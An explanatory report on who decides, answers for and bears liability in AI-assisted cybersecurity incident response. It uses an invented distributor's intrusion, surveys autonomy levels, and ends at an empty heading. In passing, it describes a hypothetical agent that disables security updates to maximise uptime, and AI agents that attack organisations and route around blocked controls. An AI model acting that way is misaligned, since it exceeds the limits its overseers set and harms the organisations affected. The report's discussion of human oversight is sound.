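# Human responsibility for containing attacks, answering for breaches and accepting risk when AI is involved in security

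## Three security decisions and the people who answer for them

Cybersecurity incident response means finding an attack on an organisation's computers, stopping it and repairing the damage. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the previous edition of its incident response guidance in 2012, incidents were relatively rare, and an organisation's own specialists usually dealt with one in a day or two. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), describes frequent incidents, recoveries that take weeks or months, and a response that involves executives, lawyers, press officers and outside contractors as well as technicians.

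*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 78% of the practitioners surveyed use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. Some 39% named automated incident response among their uses. Only 7% of those using AI described their deployment as fully autonomous, so people still hold most of the authority and face three difficult decisions. Someone must decide whether to contain an attack (stop it spreading by isolating a computer, locking an account or cutting a network link) when doing so also disrupts the organisation's own business. If data leaks, someone must establish what the law requires and who answers for the breach. When the organisation cannot repair a weakness soon, someone must decide whether to keep operating with it.

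### One incident from alert to aftermath

This example uses an invented company, a dental supplies distributor with 900 employees. At 2.10 on a Saturday morning, a script starts on an accounts clerk's laptop and begins reading the passwords saved in the web browser. The laptop runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches individual computers for suspicious activity and can stop a process or isolate the machine from the network. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021) gave US agencies instructions for adopting EDR and defined it as continuous monitoring combined with "rules-based automated response and analysis capabilities".

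The software sends an alert to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks, judges alerts and responds. The company's own SOC works office hours, and a contractor's analysts take over at night. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) lists round-the-clock monitoring among the functions that organisations most commonly outsource.

The analyst on shift has to judge whether this is a false positive, an alert that treats harmless activity as an attack. The company's IT staff also run scripts at night, and many alerts turn out to be false positives. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. It also quotes several figures for the share of false positives, the lowest being "as much as 80%".

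This alert is real. The clerk is asleep, so isolating the laptop disrupts almost nothing, and the analyst does it at 2.25. By then the intruder has used a stolen password to log in to the server that schedules warehouse deliveries. The breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to another, was under fifteen minutes. Isolating the server would shut the intruder out, but it would also stop Saturday's deliveries to some 2,000 dental practices. The attack and the containment each have a blast radius, meaning the number of systems, people and business activities affected. The attack's could grow to every machine on the network, while the containment's is a morning's deliveries.

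The analyst calls the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of the company's security. The CISO wakes the operations director, who is the business owner of the delivery system, the manager whose part of the company depends on it. At 2.50 the CISO tells the analyst to isolate the server.

On Monday investigators find that the intruder copied a payroll file with the names and bank details of all 900 employees. The company's lawyers decide whom to notify. The list may include the employees and a regulator, the public authority that enforces the relevant law and can penalise the company for breaking it.

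The delivery software runs only on an operating system that no longer gets security updates from its manufacturer, and a replacement is eight months away. The company can restrict who connects to the server, but this will leave some residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. An AI tool that ranks weaknesses has proposed leaving this one unfixed. The CISO advises tighter restrictions in the meantime, and the chief executive signs a risk acceptance. This is a decision, made by someone with authority to bind the organisation, to operate with a known residual risk.

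### Four meanings of responsibility

When the company's board of directors reviews the incident, one director asks who was responsible for isolating the laptop. The question has four correct answers. The EDR software isolated it. The contractor's analyst made the decision. The CISO answers for that decision, although she was asleep at the time, because the company has made her the accountable person. An accountable person is the named person who must explain and answer for a decision, whoever or whatever carried it out. The company itself is liable if isolating the laptop, or failing to act sooner, breaks a legal duty. Liability is a legal duty to bear a penalty or pay compensation, and it can apply to an organisation, a person or both.

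Who decides depends largely on documents the company wrote before the attack. Nelson and colleagues write that an incident response policy usually states which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. They add that an organisation's leadership may reserve decisions on high-impact actions for itself, such as shutting down a critical service. Where a contractor runs the SOC, they want the contract to define the contractor's authority to act on the customer's behalf, including whether it may deactivate a service immediately. The dental distributor's contract lets the contractor isolate laptops but not servers, so the analyst could act alone at 2.25 but had to make a phone call soon afterwards. In the same guidance, asset owners offer insight into priorities and receive updates but are not given a veto, so the business owner has less authority than the title suggests.

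Directors often answer for decisions they had no part in making. The *Cyber Security Board Toolkit* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) places ultimate accountability to shareholders with the board. But executives make most of the decisions and the board oversees the result, and the NCSC's *Board level cyber discussions* describes the idea that boards make them all as a common misconception. The UK Government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* keeps to the same division by addressing boards and directors rather than the people who manage security day to day. The distributor's directors may therefore have to account to shareholders for a server shutdown that nobody consulted them about.

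In the US federal government, the same official decides whether to accept a risk and answers for that decision. NIST's glossary defines this *authorizing official* as a senior official who can "formally assume responsibility" for running a system once its risk is low enough to accept. In several versions of the definition, that risk includes harm to other organisations and to the nation. A private company has no such post unless it creates one. In the invented case, the chief executive accepts the risk, and responsibility for it, by signing.

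An AI system can carry out an action and, within limits, decide whether to take it. But people and organisations still answer for the action and bear the liability, because an AI system has no assets to pay a fine with and holds no office from which shareholders could remove it.

### Fixed rules and AI agents

Security software acted without case-by-case human approval long before AI agents existed. An EDR rule might isolate any machine on which an unknown script opens the browser's password store. Many SOCs also run automated playbooks, chains of if-then steps that handle routine events such as a phishing email. Given the same input, such a rule produces the same action, so a person can read it, test it and know what they are approving. But fixed rules are rigid, and Mohsin and colleagues observe that they often fail to adapt to new patterns of attack. The distinction between these rules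 and AI can also blur, because a playbook can contain both a machine-learning model that scores how suspicious a file looks and a fixed rule that acts on the score.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a typical agent as a large language model joined to tools, outside data, memory and a means of planning. Its operator gives it a goal and need not specify the steps. An agent told to contain the intrusion on the clerk's laptop could search the login records, find the stolen password in use on the delivery server, lock the clerk's account and move to isolate the server, all without anyone having written out that sequence beforehand.

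This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also makes an agent hard to approve in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because the model's output is partly random and the information around it changes. An agent may also reach its goal in an unwelcome way. For example, one told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. When several agents share a task, fragmented logs can make it hard to tell which one caused an error. The agencies advise organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable for these systems and who owns the risk.

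Someone who writes a fixed rule chooses the action, whereas someone who deploys an agent chooses a goal, a set of tools and some limits, and the company must answer for whatever the agent then does. Practitioners have some reason to be wary of this. About two-thirds of Bromiley's respondents said that AI guidance had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. Only 30% were confident in AI confirming a real threat without human review. The contractor's analyst had to make that judgement at 2.10, and everything afterwards depended on it.

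### Five levels of autonomy

AI in a SOC can range from a tool that summarises alerts to an agent that isolates servers without being asked. In a July 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) contrasted traditional AI systems, which mainly generate information for people to review, with agents that make decisions and take actions with limited human intervention. It recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. An autonomy level describes how independently AI may take one kind of action, and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, distinguishes five such levels. Because each level applies to a kind of action rather than the whole system, the same agent may read logs on its own but need permission to isolate a machine.

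| Level | Division of work | Example: the clerk's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person does all the work. | The analyst reads the EDR alert, investigates the script and isolates the laptop. |
| Advisory | AI recommends; a person performs every action. | AI identifies the script as a password thief and recommends isolation. The analyst isolates the laptop. |
| Supervised | AI performs the action after a person approves it. | AI prepares the isolation and waits. The analyst approves, and AI cuts the connection. |
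| Conditional | AI acts within set limits; a person handles exceptions. | AI isolates the laptop at once, because the limits cover laptops with high-confidence alerts. It refers the server to the analyst. |
| Independent | AI acts on its own; a person audits afterwards. | AI isolates the laptop and any other machine it judges compromised. The analyst reviews the log on Monday. |

The largest step is from Supervised to Conditional, where AI first acts without a person's approval of each action. At Supervised, every isolation passes through an approval gate, the point at which a person must approve an action before it takes effect. At Conditional, the gate is replaced by pre-authorisation, which means a person has decided in advance that AI may take a defined action under defined conditions without asking. That person made the decision for laptops in general, perhaps months earlier, and could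 not know whose laptop would be isolated or what its owner would be doing at the time. The decision on the individual case therefore passes to AI. The step from Advisory to Supervised hands over only the carrying out, though it may look more dramatic to an analyst because the software starts to operate the controls. The CISO answers for the isolation at all five levels.

The names and numbers for these levels are not standard. Mohsin and colleagues also describe five levels, numbered 0 to 4: manual, AI-assisted, semi-autonomous, conditionally autonomous and fully autonomous. Most match the table closely, but Level 2 does not. It is described as "AI Acts with Human Approval", yet it requires approval only for critical actions. In their example, software that detects malware starts isolating machines automatically, but waits for an analyst before isolating critical servers or privileged accounts.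 Under the SANS Institute's definitions, that arrangement is Conditional for the clerk's laptop and Supervised for the delivery server. A manager who agreed to "Level 2" believing that an analyst would approve every isolation would have taken the largest step between levels without realising it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI that builds, defends and tests software, includes "approved autonomy" and "bounded autonomy", which roughly correspond to the Supervised and Conditional levels but have stricter conditions. Under approved autonomy, the person must see the evidence and form a view before seeing the machine's recommendation. Bounded autonomy covers only reversible actions with limited consequences.

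Most organisations appear to have stopped at Supervised. In *Cybersecurity Operations*, a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, 70% of security professionals said that AI in their SOC can act with human approval. Another 14% said that it can act independently, including taking some remedial actions, 13% that it only recommends, and 2% that it plays no part in decisions. The survey asked for one level for the whole SOC, so a company that pre-authorises only the isolation of laptops could reasonably have chosen either of the two highest answers. Many of these answers may also not reflect a deliberate choice. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined SOC workflow. Most of the others use AI individually, without organisational structure or consistent checks, so the level in their SOCs may depend on which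 analyst is on shift.

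## Which decisions should stay with a person

Someone has to decide which level of autonomy suits each kind of action. Writers disagree mainly about whether people should apply their judgement before each action, in advance for all actions, or afterwards.

### Approval, policy and audit

The most cautious view is that a person should approve every consequential action. Patel and Weinbaum come close to this view in *When machines judge without knowing*, though they do not demand approval each time a laptop is isolated. They accept AI's help in correlating signals and summarising threat reports, but want its output to be one input to human deliberation. They object when "augmentation quietly becomes substitution", because analysts rarely have complete information and part of their skill is deciding when not to act. The Australian Signals Directorate offers a more practical version of this view,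 advising organisations to require approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

Others would have a person set the policy and let AI act within it, as with the "bounded autonomy" in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. In *Assume Autonomy*, Ferguson (2026) urges security leaders to rethink authority and oversight before decisions at machine speed outpace human control. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that companies will soon run thousands of their own AI agents, and that keeping a person in the loop is not always the recommended safeguard.

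The most permissive view is that AI should act broadly while people audit the results. Aubley (2026), in *The Defender's Dilemma*, calls autonomous AI essential because traditional security methods are struggling to keep pace. A follow-up four days later, *Autonomous AI Defense*, was subtitled *It's Time to Take AI Off the Leash*. Auditing works best when people can still reverse what AI did. An auditor at the dental distributor who reads the log on Monday can reconnect the delivery server, but it is too late to deliver Saturday's orders on time. This approach therefore needs a fast way to stop an agent. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, suggests measuring how long a security team takes to shut down its own agents.

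### The argument from speed

Supporters of policies set in advance and supporters of auditing both argue that if an intruder can spread before a person has read the alert, a defence that needs a person's approval will come late.

The usual evidence is breakout time. The security company CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018, and its *Why “Breakout Time” Is Critical to Your Security Strategy* gives the first average as 1 hour and 58 minutes, based on 30 trillion security events in 2017. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) puts the 2025 average for eCrime, meaning financially motivated attacks, at 29 minutes, with the fastest case at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest (2026), which sells AI-based security operations, found an average of 34 minutes, down from 48 in 2024, and a fastest case of four minutes. It also reports that organisations using AI and automation contain threats in four minutes,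 compared with 16 hours by hand. ReliaQuest calls the 16 hours an upper limit in one sentence and an average in another, so it is best treated as a rough figure.

Attacks run by AI agents may leave defenders even less time. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. At one Argentine healthcare organisation, security controls blocked an agent's first attempt, and it switched to another route 29 seconds later. Seventeen minutes after that, it had taken five scrambled passwords from the domain controller, the server that checks everyone's logins. In July 2026 an Amazon decoy system recorded an agent completing an attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. CrowdStrike is now moving away from breakout time because its executives think it has become too short to be worth measuring.

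Attackers also tend to strike when the people who could approve a response are off work. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 cases the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025, found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside local business hours. Much of the delay in getting approval may therefore come from finding someone to give it. In September 2026 AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit. According to Columbus, the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount its first response and nine more hours to contain it. Its response team had to assemble in person, so a company with a night shift should respond faster, though the distributor's contractor had a night shift and still took 25 minutes to get permission to isolate the server.

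### How much the speed figures support

Both companies calculate breakout time from intrusions they see themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) describes ReliaQuest's data as an analysis of customer incidents, and in 2022 CrowdStrike credited the calculation to its own threat-hunting team. Their customers may not resemble other organisations, and both companies sell products that promise a faster response. The averages also leave out some of the defenders' successes, because an intruder stopped on the first computer has no breakout time.

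CrowdStrike's 29-minute breakout time excludes government-backed intruders, who often work slowly on purpose. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that espionage cases went undetected for a median of 122 days. But breakout time can also make attacks look slower than they are, because it does not capture thefts from online services in which the intruder never moves to a second computer. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group capable of such thefts, SNARKY SPIDER, that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

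In many attacks, the main delay is in detection. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, summarised by Kutscher, the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days. In the cases Sophos handled, attackers typically took data about 79 hours after the attack began, less than two hours before they were detected, so faster approval after the alert would not have saved that data.

AI agents do not yet carry out most attacks, either. Rapid7's *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks*, published in October 2026, finds that attackers have been slower to adopt AI agents than the technology allows. Sophos found only one verified use of generative AI by an attacker in its year of cases, though that year ended before the agent-run campaigns of summer 2026. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike had already recorded three times as many intrusions by agents in the second half of 2026 as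 in the first, so people may not carry out most attacks for much longer.

In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, agrees that attacks are fast but denies that AI is the answer. He notes that attacks spread at machine speed long before generative AI. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds. He argues that the defences that stop even the fastest attacks don't need AI, and that language models are among the slowest forms of automation. This seems right for the clerk's laptop, where a fixed EDR rule could cut the connection before an AI agent had finished reading the alert.

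The number of alerts is a better reason to involve AI. CrowdStrike's threat hunters receive more than 14 million leads a day, which the company considers too many for people to review. But CrowdStrike uses AI mainly to sort and rank the leads, and its hunters still decide which to investigate.

The argument from speed therefore supports less than the people who use it often want. It is a good argument for letting software isolate the clerk's laptop at 2.10 instead of 2.25. But AI acting within a policy can do this as quickly as AI with broad authority, so speed alone gives no reason to prefer auditing. The case for broad authority depends more on the possibility that an attacker that changes route after 29 seconds might do something no policy-writer expected. Speed has little bearing on the distributor's other decisions. Its lawyers had longer than 29 minutes to decide whom to notify, and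 nobody needed to accept the risk of the old delivery software by morning.

### Reasons for keeping a person

Some of the reasons people give for keeping a human in these decisions require only that a person choose the policy and answer for it, while others require a person to decide each case.

A common reason for leaving decisions to a person is that a model cannot bear a penalty, so somebody else must. This supports making a person answer for the policy an agent follows, but gives little support to having a person approve each action. The company pays the regulator's fine whether an analyst or an agent isolated the server. Regulators also fine companies partly to make them more careful, and the people who can be more careful about an agent are those who choose, test and limit it. A supporter of approval might reply that an analyst who could be sacked for a reckless decision will take more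 care than a model. That depends on how well people review AI's recommendations in practice.

The law sometimes names the person or body who must decide. In a US federal agency, for example, only the authorising official can accept a system's risk, so the agency cannot let AI do so under a general policy. The named decision-maker has to decide the case, however fast or accurate the AI may be. Much of the time, though, the law places a duty on the organisation, such as keeping personal data secure, and leaves it to arrange the work. Someone must answer for those arrangements, but the duty rarely settles who should disconnect a laptop from the network. The law is also a reason to keep a decision with a person only while the rule is in force. A legislature could change the rule, and anyone who wanted to defend it would need a different argument.

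A decision should also stay with a person when it trades one group's interests against another's. Isolating the delivery server protects the 900 employees whose data is at risk, but leaves 2,000 dental practices waiting for supplies. Patel and Weinbaum describe the same tension between an aggressive response, which can disrupt legitimate users, and a slow one, which can expose personal data. They argue that language models cannot handle this tension because the models do not understand an organisation's tolerance for risk or the harm that may follow.

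This claim about understanding is a weak basis for a lasting rule because it depends on what models can do in a given year. A company can also write down its priorities and have AI apply them at three in the morning, when its managers' judgment is at its worst. The managers may not be impartial either, since the operations director, for example, has a department to protect.

A better argument is that people who lose out from a choice can reasonably expect to know who made it and have someone to complain to. Whether a person must decide each case depends on whether someone could have weighed the interests beforehand. With laptops, someone usually can, because isolating one mainly means losing a few hours of one employee's work. The harm from isolating the delivery server varies much more. On a quiet Sunday there might be none, but on a Saturday morning 2,000 practices would lose a day's supplies.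 Unless the company has already weighed such circumstances, a person should decide.

Shabad (2026), a former CISO, sets a more demanding condition in *The three-year test*, arguing that only a decision's author can answer for it, meaning someone who understood the context, weighed the trade-offs and could have chosen differently. Managers who hand decisions to an AI agent can describe afterwards what it did, but in Shabad's view they cannot answer for those decisions, however complete the audit trail. The test is whether a senior leader could defend a significant decision made three years ago, under hostile questioning and without preparation or documents.

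Shabad's main example is Danske Bank, whose chief executive resigned in 2018 on the day the bank published its own investigation into a money-laundering scandal. Denmark's financial regulator found that the bank's directors and executives could not answer some of the regulator's questions because the bank had documented its decision-making poorly. The example supports only part of Shabad's argument. The bank's leaders had not handed their decisions to AI agents, so keeping people in charge does not guarantee that anyone can answer questions about those decisions. The regulator's finding also suggests that records matter more than Shabad allows.

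For routine actions, Shabad's condition is also easier to meet when someone answers for the policy than when someone approves every action. An analyst who approves forty isolations in a night will remember few of them three years later and may not have understood them all at the time. The manager who decided that AI may isolate laptops is much more likely to be able to explain why. The delivery server is different because the reasons for isolating it depend on the circumstances of one particular night, and only someone who considered those circumstances can give a proper account of the decision.

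Shabad warns that people develop judgement by doing the analysis that companies now automate, and that experienced staff take their knowledge with them when they retire. A company that lets AI handle every routine case, such as a compromised laptop, may eventually have nobody who knows enough about intrusions to write a sensible policy for responding to them.

### Control and blame

Philosophers have long discussed a version of Shabad's condition, and Andreas Matthias applied it to learning machines in *The responsibility gap* (2004). On the traditional account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine can usually meet this condition, because the machine behaves as its designer specified. But Matthias argued that nobody can, even in principle, fully predict how a learning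 machine will behave, so it would be unjust to hold its maker or operator responsible for what it does. He expected society to keep using such machines and therefore to face a gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly take responsibility. An AI agent might create such a gap, unlike a fixed EDR rule.

One reply to Matthias is that people can foresee a kind of harm without being able to predict each instance. The CISO cannot know which machine an agent will isolate next, but can know that it will sometimes isolate the wrong one and can decide whether the benefit is worth that risk. The law often doesn't require prediction either. Employers, for example, may have to pay for harm that their employees cause at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. Rules like this can close the gap for liability, but they do less for blame, because a CISO who had no way to learn about an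 agent's failures seems less blameworthy than one who ignored a bad test result.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took up the problem of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" came from debates over autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people to keep control of lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that a system can act without direct human control and still be under meaningful human control, if it meets two conditions:

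- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person in the chain of design and operation understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A policy that lets AI isolate laptops could meet both conditions. It would fail the tracking condition if the agent isolated the laptop that staff were using to coordinate their response to an attack, because the people who deployed the agent had every reason to keep that machine connected. It would fail the tracing condition if the CISO signed the policy on the vendor's word and nobody in the chain understood the agent. Requiring human approval does not guarantee that either condition is met, because an analyst who clicks "approve" on an alert they don't understand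 adds little to either.

This account is hard to apply. When the CISO and the operations director disagree, someone still has to decide whose reasons the system should track, so the account doesn't resolve their conflict of interests. An agent can also respond to the right reasons in every test and then face an attack nobody thought to test for. A company might satisfy tracing on paper by appointing someone to "understand" the agent without giving them the time or access to do so.

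In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person kept in the loop of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure despite having little control over it. She compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the system is protected at the operator's expense. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a confusing situation. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how the automation had shaped their task.

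The contractor's night analyst could end up in the same position, with thirty seconds to respond to an AI recommendation to isolate a server, no way to check the evidence and a target for clearing alerts. If the isolation turns out to be a damaging mistake, the log will record that a person approved it. Requiring a person to approve every action may therefore provide someone to blame but little extra control.

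Defenders of approval can fairly reply that Elish's argument counts only against bad approval, and that an analyst with enough time, good evidence and real power to refuse is not a moral crumple zone. But a SOC that receives thousands of alerts a day cannot provide those conditions for every alert, so the reply supports careful approval of only a few actions. Removing the analyst would not solve the problem either, because the blame could shift to a CISO who signed a policy under pressure to cut costs.

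### Sorting the decisions

An organisation can put these arguments to work by asking four questions about each decision:

- **Legal reservation:** does a law, a contract or the organisation's own rules say who must decide?
- **Reversibility:** can the organisation undo the action and its effects within a few hours?
- **Reach:** how large is the action's blast radius? The answer should count every time AI may act under the same policy, since isolating one laptop is a nuisance and isolating 400 in a minute closes the business.
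- **Conflict of interests:** does the action help one group at another's expense, in a way that nobody has weighed in advance?

If a rule reserves a decision for a particular person or body, that person or body should make it. A person should also decide when there is a serious conflict that nobody has weighed, or when the action has wide reach and lasting effects. AI can take the remaining actions under a policy that a named person answers for. The table applies this test to six decisions at the distributor.

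| Decision | Reversible? | Reach | Conflict of interests? | Reserved? | Who decides the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one internet address | Yes, in minutes | Usually small | Rarely | No | AI, under a policy |
| Isolate the clerk's laptop | Yes, apart from some lost work | One employee | Little | No | AI, under a policy |
| Lock all 900 staff accounts | The locks are, but the lost work is not | The whole company | Yes: security against every department's work | Perhaps, by company rules | A person |
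| Isolate the delivery server | The isolation is, but missed deliveries are not | About 2,000 dental practices | Yes: employees' data against customers' supplies | Yes: the contract withholds it from the contractor | A person |
| Decide whether to tell employees about the stolen payroll file | No | 900 employees | Yes: the company's reputation against employees' chance to protect themselves | The law may leave no choice; the duty falls on the company | A person |
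| Accept the weakness in the delivery software for a year | The acceptance is, but a breach in the meantime is not | Everyone who depends on the system or has data within its reach | Yes: the company's savings against other people's losses | Yes in US federal agencies; elsewhere by company rules | A person |

Some of these answers can change. The CISO and the operations director might agree in advance that AI may isolate the delivery server at night if staff can restore it before the first lorry leaves. They would then have weighed the conflict and made the action reversible in practice. If they also changed the contract, AI could isolate the server at 2.11 without waking anyone. Short breakout times are a good reason to discuss this before an attack. The risk acceptance is less suited to such an arrangement, because a year gives the chief executive plenty of time to consider the case.

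## Weighing an attack's spread against the disruption of stopping it

Isolating the dental distributor's delivery server made sense only if it prevented more harm than the missed deliveries caused. Whoever makes that comparison, whether the CISO on the phone at 2.50 or an AI acting under a policy, has to estimate both harms within minutes from incomplete evidence.

### What the responder knows and can do

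At 2.25 the analyst knew about the stolen password and the login to the server, but not whether the intruder held other passwords, had copied any files or planned to install ransomware. Nelson and colleagues suggest establishing at this point how critical the affected machine is, how the incident is affecting operations and data, how far the attack has progressed, who the attacker seems to be and how easily the organisation could recover. They consider the size of an incident one of the hardest things to determine. A superficial search can leave an intruder active on machines that nobody is watching.

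The available actions run from narrow to wide. The table gives typical effects at the distributor.

| Action | What it interrupts | Effect on evidence | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one internet address | Traffic to that address | None | Minutes |
| Stop a suspicious program | One program on one machine | Loses whatever the program held in memory | Minutes |
| Isolate the clerk's laptop | One person's work | Memory and disk survive if the laptop stays on | Minutes |
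| Lock the clerk's account | One person's work on every system | Login records survive | Minutes, plus a new password |
| Cut all remote access | Everyone working from home, and perhaps the contractor's own analysts | Little | Minutes to hours |
| Isolate the delivery server | Deliveries to about 2,000 practices | Memory and disk survive if the server stays on | Minutes to reconnect, days to clear the backlog |
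| Block a whole network zone | Every system in the zone | Little, until staff start rebuilding machines | Days or weeks, if staff must first check or rebuild the machines |

How responders stop a machine also affects what evidence survives. NETSCOUT's *Understanding NIST SP 800-61* explains that shutting a computer down stops the attack but destroys volatile evidence, while disconnecting the network cable preserves what is in memory. That may include the malicious program itself, if it was never written to disk. The 2012 edition of NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* recommended taking a snapshot of a suspect machine early, before responders accidentally altered it.

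Disconnecting a machine can also cause the damage it is meant to prevent. NIST gave the example of a malicious program that regularly checks whether it can reach another computer. When a responder cuts the connection, the check fails, and the program may overwrite or encrypt the whole disk.

Some organisations deliberately delay containment by diverting the intruder into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they can watch the intruder and collect evidence. Nelson and colleagues want the legal department to discuss this beforehand and warn that the intruder may gain more access or compromise other systems in the meantime. In 2012 NIST was stricter and advised against watching a live intruder anywhere but in a sandbox. It pointed out that an organisation that knowingly leaves a compromised system running may be liable if the attacker uses it against someone else.

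### NIST's criteria

The 2012 guide, also known as SP 800-61 revision 2, listed six criteria for choosing a containment strategy:

- the potential damage to resources, and their theft
- the need to preserve evidence
- the availability of services, including those provided to outsiders
- the time and resources needed to carry out the strategy
- its effectiveness, since some strategies contain only part of an incident
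- its duration, from an emergency workaround lasting four hours to a permanent solution

NIST advised organisations to write a separate strategy for each major type of incident, because decisions are much easier to make when the procedures already exist.

Revision 3, which replaced the guide in April 2025, has no such list. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details of incident response now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, to be covered in one static publication. They suggest that each organisation write its own criteria based on the type of incident, how long the containment will last, and some of the facts they recommend establishing about the incident.

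They also ask organisations to consider automating some containment, such as quarantining malicious software or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. Outside companies could have similar authority, such as an internet provider that automatically blocks a flood of traffic meant to knock a customer offline. But responders should still be able to choose and carry out containment by hand.

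Neither edition gives a method for weighing the criteria against each other, although they conflict in cases such as the delivery server.

### A rule for comparing the losses

One method is to compare, in money, the average loss that containment would prevent with the average loss it would cause. The first is *pB*, where *p* is the probability that the attack is real and *B* is the further loss that containment would prevent if it is. The second is *D*, the cost of the disruption. Losses that have already happened don't count, because no decision made now can change them.

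| | Attack is real (probability *p*) | False positive (probability 1 − *p*) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain | *D* | *D* | *D* |
| Leave running | *B* | 0 | *pB* |

A responder who contains the system loses *D* whether or not the attack is real. One who leaves it running loses *B* only if the attack is real, an expected loss of *pB*, where *p* is the probability that it is real. Containment therefore has the lower expected loss when *pB* is greater than *D*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *D*/*B*.

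Suppose that isolating the clerk's laptop costs £200 in lost work and would prevent a further loss of £50,000. Isolation is then worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 200 ÷ 50,000, which is 0.4%, or one in 250. If one alert in five is real, isolating the laptop prevents an average loss of £10,000. Even if only one in a hundred is real, the company should isolate first and investigate afterwards.

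Now suppose the suspicious activity is on the distributor's ordering system. Shutting it down would cost £500,000 and, if the activity is an attack, prevent a loss of £2 million, so the threshold is 25%. If the probability of an attack is 20%, a shutdown would save £400,000 on average, less than it costs, so the company should keep the system running while it investigates. If the analyst then finds that the login came from a country where the company has no staff, the probability might rise to 60%. The average saving would be £1.2 million, and the company should shut the system down.

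Investigation is therefore much more useful for the ordering system than for the laptop, where almost nothing the analyst might find would change the decision. This is another reason to let software isolate laptops and to save people's attention for cases where a wrong decision would do more harm. Waiting for more evidence or for someone's approval also gives the intruder more time to work.

An AI tool's confidence score of 90% can be used as the probability *p* only if about nine in ten past alerts with that score were real. A SOC can check this against its own records, though those records may not apply to an unfamiliar type of attack.

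A responder can also use the rule to compare a narrow action with a wide one, as long as they count only what the wide action adds. Suppose the distributor could block staff logins to the ordering system while customers continued to order. This would cost £50,000 and prevent £1.2 million of the £2 million loss. Shutting the whole system down would add £450,000 of disruption and prevent another £800,000, so the extra step is worthwhile only if the probability is above 56%. The narrow action is the best choice at any probability between about 4% and 56%. If the narrow action weren't available, a full shutdown would be worthwhile above 25%.

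### What the rule leaves out

*B* is usually the hardest of the three figures to estimate, and a responder who uses the most likely loss can get the wrong answer. Suppose that four times in five an intruder on the ordering system does £200,000 of damage, and one time in five installs ransomware that costs £9.2 million. The average is £2 million, which gives the same 25% threshold as before. But the most likely loss is £200,000, less than the £500,000 cost of containment, so a responder who used that figure would never shut the system down.

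The company's own figures also omit harm to outsiders. If each of the 2,000 practices lost £300 because it could not order supplies, the total cost of the shutdown would be £1.1 million and the threshold would rise to 55%. Counting the harm to people whose data the intruder might steal would lower the threshold. A company that looks only at its own accounts could therefore contain too readily or too slowly, depending on which outsiders would lose more.

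Money is a poor measure when someone's safety is at stake. Isolating a hospital server may delay blood test results that doctors need within the hour, but leaving it connected may let an intruder block or alter them. A hospital should first rule out any action that leaves patients without a safe alternative, such as delivering results by telephone, and then choose among the remaining actions by comparing their costs.

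Using averages also gives no extra weight to a loss that would destroy the company. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of an attack that would cost the distributor £60 million and bankrupt it. The average loss is £300,000, so under the rule the distributor would not accept a £500,000 shutdown. The owners might reasonably pay the £500,000 anyway, as people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to claim.

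How much disruption a company can withstand depends on its finances. The British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) was attacked in April 2025 and expected to lose £300 million in profit. In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), M&S chairman Archie Norman told MPs that the company had earlier made less than half its current profit and carried £2 billion of debt. Had the attack come then, he said, "I think we would have been kippered".

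### The Co-op's shutdown

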